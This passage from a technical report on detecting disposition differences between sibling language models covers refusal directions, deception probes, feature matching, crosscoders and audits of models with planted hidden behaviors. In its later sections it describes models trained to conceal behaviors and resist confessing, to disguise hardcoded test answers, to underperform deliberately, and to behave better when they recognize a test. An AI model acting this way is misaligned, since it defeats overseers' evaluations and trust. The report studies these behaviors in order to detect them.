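A ceiling effect can also make a poorly matched direction look good. The receiving models' own directions raised compliance with plainly worded harmful requests to between 80% and 98%, which left little room to tell a good direction from a mediocre one. In three models, rotated directions had 0.90 to 1.20 times the full effect, even though their cosine with the nearest of the model's own candidate directions was only about 0.5. In three others, rotated directions with a cosine above 0.9 had only 0.59 to 0.79 times the full effect, and the ceiling doesn't explain that shortfall. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can carry a refusal direction to another run, but they don't conclude that the rotated direction matches the receiving model's own.

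A high cosine between a mapped direction and the receiving model's own direction is also not enough to show that the direction transferred. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that a flexible map between architectures tends to send any direction toward the receiving model's refusal direction, and that even a random starting direction could reach a cosine of 0.515. A useful control is to fit the map on mismatched pairs of inputs, which lowered their cosine from 0.95 to 0.17. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also uses shuffled pairs and random directions as controls.

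Chang and colleagues built a "harm" direction to compare with refusal, but it failed before any transfer between runs. They built it from the same harmful and harmless instructions, using activations at the last token of each instruction. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the direction mostly reflected how the instruction ended, with the identity of the last token explaining 97% to 99% of the variance in the projections. The likely cause is that 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, but only 19% of the harmless ones did.

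This flaw produced both false agreement and false divergence between siblings. Harm projections correlated at 0.99 between siblings that both had the flaw. In four data recipes, one of the three runs lacked it and correlated with its siblings at only 0.13 to 0.18. The recipe studied most closely was one of these four, so studying it alone would have suggested that siblings differ more about harm than about refusal. In the other 21 recipes, subtracting the average for each last token lowered the correlation between siblings' harm projections to 0.74, about the same as for refusal. The link between refusal projections and refusal remained after the same correction, at 0.580.

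Deception probes can lead to similar mistakes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers "truth" probes trained only in contexts where the model should answer honestly. In those contexts, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so the training data cannot determine which of them the probe detects. The two answers are opposites on yes-or-no questions where the task calls for a lie. There, a probe that tracks the answer the task calls for scores below chance as a truth detector, even if the model still represents the truth.

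*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples in its dataset may contain no deception, because the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. Its probes scored these examples the same as those in which the model lied, so they had learned to detect the instruction to lie. Such a probe could transfer perfectly between two siblings even if only one of them lies when told to.

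## Comparing features, circuits and the effects of ablations

If a refusal direction from one model works in its sibling after a rotation, both models have such a direction, but this result doesn't show how either model computes it. To compare how siblings compute something, researchers look for corresponding features in the activations, look for corresponding circuits (groups of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out a task), or compare the effects of deleting each component. Here, "mechanism" means the series of steps inside the network, whereas Lubana and colleagues used the word for a model's pattern of responses to altered inputs.

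### One task, two algorithms

Adding numbers on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1, is simple enough that researchers can write down the possible mechanisms in full. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. They found two algorithms, both of which start by placing each number on a circle.

The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. On a twelve-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For 10 and 3, it is 26% of the way from the center to the rim, in the direction 15°. Doubling that angle also gives 30°.

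If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock and pizza scores are both highest at the correct answer, but the pizza score is also multiplied by the distance from the circle's center to the midpoint between the two numbers. For 1 + 7, the numbers are opposite each other, so that distance is zero and every answer gets the same score. Networks reduce this problem by adding up scores from several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and Liu's group left a pizza network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network's accuracy was 91.4% and a clock network's was 100%.

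Logits can distinguish two fully trained networks that both add correctly, even though a count of wrong answers cannot. In a pizza network, the logit of the correct answer depends on the distance between the two inputs. To measure this, Zhong and colleagues grouped input pairs by distance and divided the logit's average standard deviation within groups by its standard deviation over all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in each input. The two responses had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network.

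These two networks were not siblings, because the pizza network had fixed, uniform attention. This made it harder for the network to learn multiplication, which the clock algorithm requires. But the paper does state that small changes in settings and initialization can lead to a different algorithm.

### Several explanations of one network

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are two algorithms. They grouped all the neurons that contribute to one representation and studied each group as a single surface. Across hundreds of circuits, networks with uniform attention and networks with learned attention formed equivalent surfaces, so they concluded that both kinds implement the same algorithm.

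*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both clock and pizza networks as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. In this account, each cluster of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates. For example, one cluster in a pizza network repeats its pattern 15 times over the 59 numbers, or about once every four numbers. If a neuron in this cluster responds strongly to a number, it also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below. The clusters in a clock network look much the same.

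The measured difference in logits remains, so the disagreement is mostly about which level of description should count as "the algorithm". Researchers could likewise disagree about whether two siblings have the same mechanism.

An explanation is non-identifiable when the evidence fits several explanations equally well. This can happen even when all of them use the same level of description. Suppose a model refuses whenever at least one of two neurons is active, and both neurons are active on exactly the harmful requests. A circuit with either neuron alone reproduces every refusal, so an automated search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return either one. If it returned a different neuron for each of two identical copies of the model, we would wrongly report that the copies refuse by different mechanisms. One safeguard is to repeat the search on a single model and count a difference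 between siblings only if it is larger than the differences between repeats.

A real difference in mechanism may have no effect on behavior. If a model has two neurons that can each produce refusals on their own, a sibling with only one of them would refuse exactly the same requests, and no set of prompts would distinguish the two models. The sibling might lose its refusals more easily under further training, because it has no backup neuron.

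### Attention heads across seeds

Before comparing circuits between siblings, one has to decide what makes two circuits the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possible standards:

- *Function:* the components do the same job.
- *Position:* they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- *Development:* they form at the same point in training.
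- *Relations:* they interact in the same way with other components.
- *Configuration:* they occupy the same region of weight space or activation space.

Trott regards function as the only strictly necessary criterion for matching attention heads between training runs. A head's number within its layer can't be used to match it, because the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary.

Trott then examined nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes, looking for heads that attend mainly to the previous token. In all of them, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves of this attention over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14M models, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

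Trott, Tigges and colleagues (2024) found similar regularity in timing when they followed several circuits, including one for subject–verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. Comparing sizes provides little evidence about how much two seeds of one size might differ.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a more specific task, working out which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. In "marinated lamb", for example, "marinated" indicates that the lamb is meat. They looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to "marinated" and found that this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in all nine 14M seeds. The head with the strongest attention of this kind was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

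Attention patterns alone don't establish that these heads have the same function. In the main 14M model, two heads in layer 3 both attended to the disambiguating word. When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other attended to "of". The second head had seemed to track meaning in the original sentences only because the disambiguating word always came immediately before the noun. Heads in sibling models could likewise match on every test sentence but behave differently on a new kind of sentence, as the fine-tuned BERT models did.

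Rivière and Trott also disabled these heads in the main 14M model, which reduced its ability to separate meanings more than disabling other heads in the same layer did. They did not repeat this across seeds, so it is unknown whether the layer 4 heads in other seeds matter as much. In the 410M model, disabling six selected heads had about a thirtieth of the effect, likely because others among its 384 heads do overlapping work, as in the example with two neurons.

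### Correlating the effects of ablations

An ablation removes a component, often by replacing its output with the average output over a dataset, and its effect is the resulting rise in loss. Ablating each component in turn gives a list of effects for each model, and one can correlate the lists of two siblings. A high correlation means the siblings depend on corresponding components to a similar degree.

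McCann compared five seeds of a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that reads sequences of three types of brackets. At each position, the model outputs the current bracket, the number of brackets still open, and whether the sequence has been valid so far. Seeds 1 to 4 used the trained input and output weights of seed 0, which stayed fixed while the rest of each network trained from scratch. McCann then searched for the reordering and rotation that best aligned each network with seed 0. The thresholds, set in advance, were a KL divergence below 0.0001 nats for outputs and a correlation above 0.99 for ablation effects.

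| Seeds compared | Output KL (nats) | Correlation of ablation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.000053 | 0.69 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.000190 | 0.54 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.000026 | 0.63 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.000024 | 0.52 |

Three of the four pairs met the KL threshold, but none met the correlation threshold. The pair with the lowest KL also had the lowest correlation. Taken at face value, these results mean that models can have nearly identical outputs and still depend on different components.

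This result calls for caution because each correlation is based on only ten components: eight attention heads and two feed-forward layers. If these were a random sample, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. The effects are also very unequal. In seed 0, removing the head that counts open brackets raised the loss by 23.00, while removing some others had no measurable effect. With effects this unequal, a Pearson correlation depends mostly on whether one or two large effects coincide.

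The correlation also depends on how heads in seed 1 are matched to heads in seed 0. McCann's search left the aligned weights far apart, with a mean squared difference of at least 0.26 in the worst-matching weight matrix, so some of the low correlation may come from pairing the wrong heads. The same problem would arise between two Pythia seeds that have the same kind of head in different layers. For example, if removing that head raises the loss by 5 nats in layer 3 of one model and layer 4 of the other, and all other effects are zero, pairing components by layer gives a negative correlation, even though the models may work in the same way.

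It is also unclear what the KL in the table compares. McCann defines it as the divergence from a specification built from seed 0's weights, but seed 0 scores 0.000174 against that specification, and an exact copy should score zero. Elsewhere the paper describes the measure as a comparison with the correct answers. If so, the table shows that all the models are almost perfect at the task, which makes their outputs similar, but it does not directly compare two siblings.

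The study also doesn't provide a usable baseline. Within a single seed, predicted and measured ablation effects correlated above 0.999, but McCann acknowledges that the prediction method makes them equal by construction. A better baseline would be the correlation between two late checkpoints of one run or two post-training twins.

### Matching autoencoder features

Heads and neurons often take part in several unrelated tasks, so many researchers compare features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Feature k has a strength

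z_k = max(0, w_k·(x − b) + β_k)

and the reconstruction is b plus the sum of z_k × d_k over all features. The encoder direction w_k and the offset β_k determine when the feature is active, and the decoder direction d_k determines what it adds to the activation. The usual way to compare two dictionaries is to pair their features one to one so that the paired decoder directions have the highest total cosine.

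McCann trained one autoencoder per seed of the bracket model. In the later layers, at least 98% of features matched a feature from another seed with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches had an average cosine of 0.89. By this standard, the seeds had learned nearly the same features. But when McCann applied the autoencoder trained on seed 0 to the other seeds' activations, its explained variance (1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average) was negative at every point inside the network. It rose to between 0.97 and 0.99 after McCann rotated the other seeds' activations to match those of seed 0. Results for nine seeds of Pythia-70m were similar, with an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99 after rotation.

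The evidence does not support McCann's broad conclusion that independently trained transformers compute the same function in rotated coordinates. One reason is that the autoencoders also reconstructed random noise, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, when the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Good reconstruction after a rotation may therefore require little more than a similar covariance.

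A stricter test is whether the same feature is active on the same tokens. In the Pythia seeds, a feature's strength on one seed's activations correlated with its strength on another's at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average, even after rotation. Fehlauer also found that the predictions of the smallest Pythia siblings were about as far apart at the end of training as at the start, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these siblings compute the same function.

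The high cosines are puzzling. If one seed's coordinates are a random rotation of another's, its decoder directions should look random in the other's coordinates. The best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.16 with a given direction, but McCann reports an average of 0.91 to 0.93 for Pythia. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random directions and many of their features hardly moved during training. Until someone explains these figures, matches between decoder directions are weak evidence that two siblings share features.

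Two dictionaries can also differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations with different seeds. According to *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026), they found that many features in one dictionary had no close counterpart in the other. A feature that appears in sibling A's dictionary but not in sibling B's might therefore also be missing from a second dictionary trained on A's activations.

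Li tested whether matched features at least do the same thing. The test removes a feature from one layer, runs the rest of the network and records the change in its output. It then does the same with the matched feature from another autoencoder. If the two changes are δ and δ′, the error is

sum of ‖δ′ − δ‖² ÷ sum of ‖δ‖²

and a pair passes if this is at most 0.25. A matched feature that changes the output in the same direction but by half as much just passes. The networks were image encoders (DINOv2 and SigLIP), each with five autoencoders per setting. Li calls a match strong if both the decoder directions and the encoder directions have a cosine above 0.7.

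| Network and layer | Strong matches | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 79% | 70% | 58% |

Between 30% and 88% of matched features had clearly different effects, even though both autoencoders described the same network. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions, so the passes were not due to chance. Fitting a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features hardly raised the pass rate, so most failures do not come from one feature splitting into several.

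High decoder cosines were not enough to pass. As a check, Li made copies of each autoencoder in which every feature kept its decoder direction but received another feature's encoder. The decoder cosines were all exactly 1, and not one of the 640 pairs passed. A good prediction required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 together with an encoder cosine of at least 0.71, which is much stricter than McCann's 0.5 for the decoder alone. An even better predictor was how closely the two features' contributions agreed at the layer itself:

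layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two features have nearly the same direction (c = 0.95) and equal overall strength (r = 1), but ρ = 0.6, their layer error is 0.86, well above the limit of 0.25. This rule was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images.

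The test would suit sibling language models, although Li did not compare siblings or language models. Siblings use the same tokens, so one could compare the changes in their next-token log-probabilities without fitting a rotation for the outputs. To interpret the pass rate between siblings, one would also need the pass rate between two autoencoders trained on the same sibling. If both rates are 40%, the comparison gives no evidence that the siblings differ.

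Siblings with perfectly matching feature directions could still have different dispositions. Suppose both have a feature for harmful requests that triggers a refusal whenever it is active. In A, it becomes active when a request scores above 2, and in B only above 3. Only A would refuse a request that scores 2.5. The feature's strength would differ between A and B on such requests, so Li's measures could detect the difference, but only if the test data contained enough of them.

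### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning a single dictionary for both models. It reads the two models' activations on the same text, each through its own encoder, and averages the results into one set of feature strengths. Each model then has its own decoder, so feature i has a direction a_i in model A and b_i in model B. A common measure of exclusivity is

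‖a_i‖ ÷ (‖a_i‖ + ‖b_i‖)

which is 1 if the feature contributes only to A, 0 if it contributes only to B and 0.5 if it contributes equally to both. Because every model has its own encoder and decoder, the two models need not share coordinates.

Ordinary crosscoders rarely find features that belong to one model alone, because training favors shared features, which reduce the reconstruction error of both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. The 500 features most biased toward Llama had an average exclusivity of 0.89, so the typical feature still had a Qwen direction about an eighth as long as its Llama direction.

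The study's solution, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the dictionary in advance into features for A, features for B and shared features. Features for A cannot help reconstruct B. The researchers first tested this on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model. The new version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts assigned to one model, while others matched no concept.

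The study argues that a safety audit should accept extra false alarms to miss fewer real differences. This is reasonable for Llama and Qwen, which surely differ in many ways, but siblings may share almost all their features. Suppose they have 1,000 features in common and 5 that are exclusive to one model. A method that finds 4 of the 5 and mislabels 2% of the shared ones would flag 24 features, 20 of them false alarms. A dictionary with sections reserved for exclusive features will also tend to fill them even if the two models are identical, because nothing prevents it from storing a shared feature twice, once for each model.

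Real models have no list of exclusive concepts, so the researchers scored exclusivity indirectly. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer a feature between them. They then steered both models with the feature and had a language model rate how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. Features from the reserved sections got the lowest similarity score more often than the most biased features of an ordinary crosscoder. But steering vectors for shared concepts also lose some of their effect when mapped between models, so a low score may reflect a poor map.

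Some of the features change behavior in recognizable ways, which is stronger evidence. One Qwen feature controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a Llama feature produced claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, the method found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Nobody specified politics or copyright as targets in advance. This is the crosscoder's main advantage over a refusal profile, which covers only the prompts that someone thought to include.

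*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses small differences between models, such as those left by fine-tuning on a narrow topic. It reports that existing crosscoders consistently miss these differences, because a rarely active feature contributes little to the average reconstruction error. Rare dispositions are hard to detect in the loss and the average KL for the same reason.

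The method adds a term to the training objective that requires the non-shared features alone to predict the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, for each pair of activations. To provide more relevant text, each model generates replies to 100,000 prompts, and both models then process all the replies, so the data include places where the two would have generated different text.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models of 1B to 9B parameters, each with a known behavior from narrow fine-tuning, such as false beliefs, emergent misalignment, a preference acquired through subliminal learning, or concealing a secret word. They steered each model with the three non-shared features that had the most extreme exclusivity. They report that the method reliably found features that cause the trained behavior, while earlier crosscoders did not, and that it matched the best methods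 that use no autoencoder. One of the features was most active on words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and steering with it affected refusals.

All ten models had a behavioral difference to find, so success on them doesn't show how often the method would flag features in two models that behave the same. The crosscoders' training text also included each model's fine-tuning data by default. Siblings that differ only in seed have no such data to include, but leaving it out reportedly made no qualitative difference.

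Neither study applied its method to pretraining siblings. The cross-architecture study compared models from different developers, and Kassem and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their own base models. Delta-Crosscoder should extend to forked siblings and post-training twins, because each pair shares coordinates. Independent siblings would first need a rotation to align their coordinates. Otherwise, even features they share would appear as differences.

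The cross-architecture method avoids this problem, but it looks for features that only one model has. The siblings that Chang and colleagues studied instead shared a refusal direction and differed in how far each prompt moved them along it. A crosscoder gives each shared feature one strength per input, averaged over the two models, so this kind of difference largely disappears. One could recover it by recording each model's encoder output before the averaging and finding the prompts where the two values differ.

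## Testing the metrics against known differences

A metric for comparing sibling models is trustworthy if it stays low when the models have no relevant differences and rises when they do. Checking this requires pairs of models whose differences are already known.

### Building a test for sibling runs

The first step is to measure each metric's noise floor, the value it gives when the two things compared do not really differ. For metrics based on sampled replies, one can compare two sets of replies from a single model. CKA, loss barriers and exact per-token KL show no difference between a model and itself, so their floor has to come from repeating the same post-training on the same base model, first with the same seed and then with a new one. The post-training twins that Chang and colleagues compared are repeats with a new seed.

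Which pairs count as "no real difference" depends on the question. To test whether a second pretraining run changed a model's dispositions, a developer can use post-training twins as the floor. If the question is whether a new data recipe changed them, the developer needs independent siblings from the old recipe instead, since any new run would differ by about that much anyway. The two kinds of pair also provide a scale for other comparisons. Refusal profiles on jailbreaks correlate at 0.984 for twins and 0.811 for independent siblings, so a pair that correlates at 0.90 is about halfway between.

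The other half of the test uses a planted difference. Researchers make two copies of a sibling and fine-tune the first on examples of some behavior, such as flattery, mixed with ordinary conversations. The second copy gets the same amount of training on ordinary conversations only. Without this control, a change in the metric might come from the extra training rather than the flattery. To vary the strength of the difference, researchers can train the behavior as a LoRA add-on and then add only a quarter or a half of it to the weights. They discard any copy whose loss on held-out text differs from the original's by more than the losses of twins differ from each other. The metric's sensitivity is the weakest planted difference that raises the metric clearly above the floor.

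No study seems to have run this complete test on sibling language models, but several have run parts of it.

### Similarity measures

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* describes a good measure as sensitive, responding to changes that affect a model's function, and specific, ignoring changes that don't. In one test, the researchers deleted principal components from the last layer of a pretrained BERT, starting with the weakest. Their noise floor was the average distance between BERTs with different pretraining seeds. The table shows how much of the layer they had to delete before each measure rose above that floor, and how far a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen by then. The probe started at 80%, and guessing gives 50%.

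| Measure | Components deleted | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations, looks best here, but it failed the specificity test. By this measure, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of a BERT with a different seed than from any other layer of its own network.

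Another test in the same paper used siblings that behave differently, the 100 fine-tuned BERTs from McCoy's study. The researchers picked the model that did best on misleading HANS sentences, then used only ordinary MNLI sentences to measure how far the other models' activations were from its own. Models that were further away also tended to differ more in HANS accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. Activations on ordinary text therefore contained some information about behavior on unusual text, which is encouraging for anyone looking for hidden dispositions.

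Those 100 models all came from a single pretraining run. The researchers repeated the test on 100 BERTs from ten pretraining runs, with ten fine-tuning seeds each. The correlations were 0.20 to 0.24 for accuracy on a test with antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 for accuracy on one with numbers. They may be low because accuracy varied less among these models, or because the measures fail when pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both vary, which would be a problem for comparing independent siblings.

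In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran six tests on 24 similarity measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. For one test, they created models with known differences by adding artificial cues to the training data. The cues matched the right answer always, sometimes or only by chance, depending on the level, and they trained five models with different seeds at each level. A good measure should rate two models from the same level as more alike than two from different levels. A measure that does so for every pair scores 1. With four levels, ranking the pairs at random would score about 0.21.

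On an image network, 17 of the 24 measures scored at least 0.97, including CKA and Procrustes distance. On BERT models that classified movie reviews, CKA scored 0.38 and Procrustes 0.43. The best measures on BERT, which compare each input's nearest neighbors in the two models, reached 0.64. Yet CKA ranked first when Klabunde and colleagues combined the results of every language test. A measure that ranks well on average may therefore fail to detect a particular difference in what models rely on. These results cover only the last hidden layer of models trained to classify, so the measures might do better on other layers.

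### Language models with planted behaviors

The models in the largest set of planted dispositions are much closer to a modern assistant. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong, secretly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, or passing off hardcoded test answers as working programs. They planted each behavior by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using a method that also penalizes confessions.

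An investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, had ten guesses to identify each behavior. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model writes many opening passages, and the audited model continues them as plain text, without chat formatting.

Tools that use activations were less helpful. On models trained on documents and evasive answers, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with penalties for confessing, they lowered it by three to four points. With sparse autoencoder features, the investigator discovered one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them and 15 of 16 with the text-completion tool.

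The form of the conversation strongly affected whether the investigator detected sycophancy. It identified deference to users in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, and in 41 of 64 when it could read transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model. A refusal profile made of single-turn prompts would have a weakness similar to that of ordinary chat.

These success rates are weak evidence of how well the metrics in this report would do, because the investigator examines one model at a time and never compares two. Every model also had a planted behavior, so the rates don't include false alarms on clean models. The collection is still useful for testing metrics, since one can compare each model with the unaltered Llama. Success varied greatly with how the behavior was planted, averaging 51.3% across tools on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.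 A metric that detects differences planted one way may therefore miss those planted another way.

Planted behaviors may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A difference that arose during a whole pretraining run could be spread much more widely.

### Comparing outputs or looking inside

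Comparing replies takes little compute, so methods that examine a model's internals should find something that comparing replies misses. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested how much one can learn from replies to 1,000 everyday prompts in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. In one method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, and software groups similar differences. In the other, a separate model reads the replies, and a sparse autoencoder identifies features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. Neither method examines the internals of the two models being compared.

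Both methods found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gives harmful advice. One description of this applied to only 17 of 500 new prompts (3.4%), but it correctly identified the model every time. The two methods were about equally good at predicting new replies. The fine-tuned model also wrote much shorter replies, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, so a metric that detects this model might be responding to length. A control copy with the same style of training would help rule that out.

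Neither method worked on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption showed when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those 57, with 200 replies each, the model's replies did not differ significantly from the original model's. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, though they did not test this.

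They also looked for the tokens on which two versions of Gemini had the highest KL divergence relative to their uncertainty. They mainly found formatting differences, such as bold text instead of headings. This supports the earlier concern that a high KL often reflects wording rather than disposition.

Other evidence for internal methods is mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an experiment by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training data more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. They also mention a study by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which testers without access to internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. But the crosscoder that Kassem and colleagues designed for narrow fine-tuning only matched a simpler analysis of activation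 differences. Forked siblings share coordinates, so the simpler analysis is a reasonable one to try on them first.

### How many samples and how many runs

Suppose a model never shows a behavior in n independent samples. If the true rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a behavior appears in none of n samples, its rate is no higher than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples. If the behavior is absent from 20 replies to one prompt, its rate on that prompt could still be as high as 14%.

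The samples have to be independent, and repeated replies to the same prompt are not. If 1% of all prompts of some kind always trigger a behavior and the rest never do, a test of 150 prompts with 20 replies each has a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) of missing every trigger, despite the 3,000 replies. A test with one reply to each of 3,000 different prompts would almost certainly include a trigger.

Showing that two siblings differ on a rare behavior takes more than one observed case. If sibling A shows the behavior in none of 3,000 replies, sibling B must show it in at least six of 3,000 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If B's true rate is 0.2%, it will reach six cases only a little more than half the time. The judge must also be very accurate, because one that mislabels 1% of refusals would produce about 30 false positives in 3,000 refusals.

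More prompts cannot make up for having few runs. Three runs give three pairs, which are not independent because each run is in two of them. Suppose refusal rates vary between runs of one recipe with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With three runs, the 95% interval for the recipe's average is about ±12 points, even if each run is measured perfectly. With ten runs, it is ±3.6 points. Three runs per recipe are also too few for a reliable comparison of two recipes. Even if the recipes do not differ, all three runs of one will refuse more often than all three runs of the other one time in ten.

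### Forecasting rare behavior

It is sometimes possible to estimate rates below 3/n by measuring probabilities instead of counting cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behavior. For most of their experiments they used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. They then convert each probability p into a score:

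score = −ln(−ln p)

The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 for the worst query in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The straight line means that it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

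Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

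This method could show that sibling B is much closer than sibling A to giving a harmful answer, even when neither has given one. But the forecasts are often several times too high or too low, so only a large gap between siblings would be convincing. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, so it cannot predict a behavior that appears only with a different kind of prompt. In theory, a model can also contain hidden behaviors that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs would find.

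### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its measured rate of harmful behavior will be too low, and siblings that differ in this ability may appear equal. Suppose sibling A complies with 1% of harmful requests, whether or not it thinks they are tests. Sibling B complies with 10% of those it takes to be real and none of those it takes to be tests. If B recognizes 90% of the test prompts, both siblings will have a measured rate of 1%, although B is ten times as likely as A to comply with a harmful request it believes is real.

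This is a practical concern for developers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* notes that Anthropic compared model internals to track how evaluation-aware behavior emerged during training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AuditBench includes a related planted behavior, in which the model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, but did much better with a tool that makes the model write the user's messages, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, both with the milder training against confessing. Detecting a behavior that depends on who seems to be asking can therefore depend heavily on the method used.

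When comparing siblings, it is sensible to include real user requests among the prompts and check whether the gap between the models is the same on them as on obvious tests. One could also deliberately make one sibling evaluation-aware. Hua and colleagues (2025) have already built such a model.

### A plan for one pair of forked siblings

Suppose A and B are 1B-parameter models that share a checkpoint, were then trained on different final pretraining data, and received the same post-training. Their losses are equal, and the developer wants to know whether their dispositions differ. The costs below assume, in round numbers, that one GPU generates 10,000 tokens per second, performs 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, and costs $3 an hour. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

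1. Repeat the post-training of each sibling with three more seeds, which gives four versions of A and four of B. At a billion tokens per run, each takes about eight hours.
2. Plant three behaviors in copies of A, such as complying with medical requests, flattering users and lying about a known fact. Use 6,000 conversations for each behavior, as AuditBench does, and add the result to the weights at three strengths. Train three control copies on ordinary conversations. This makes 12 more models at almost no cost.
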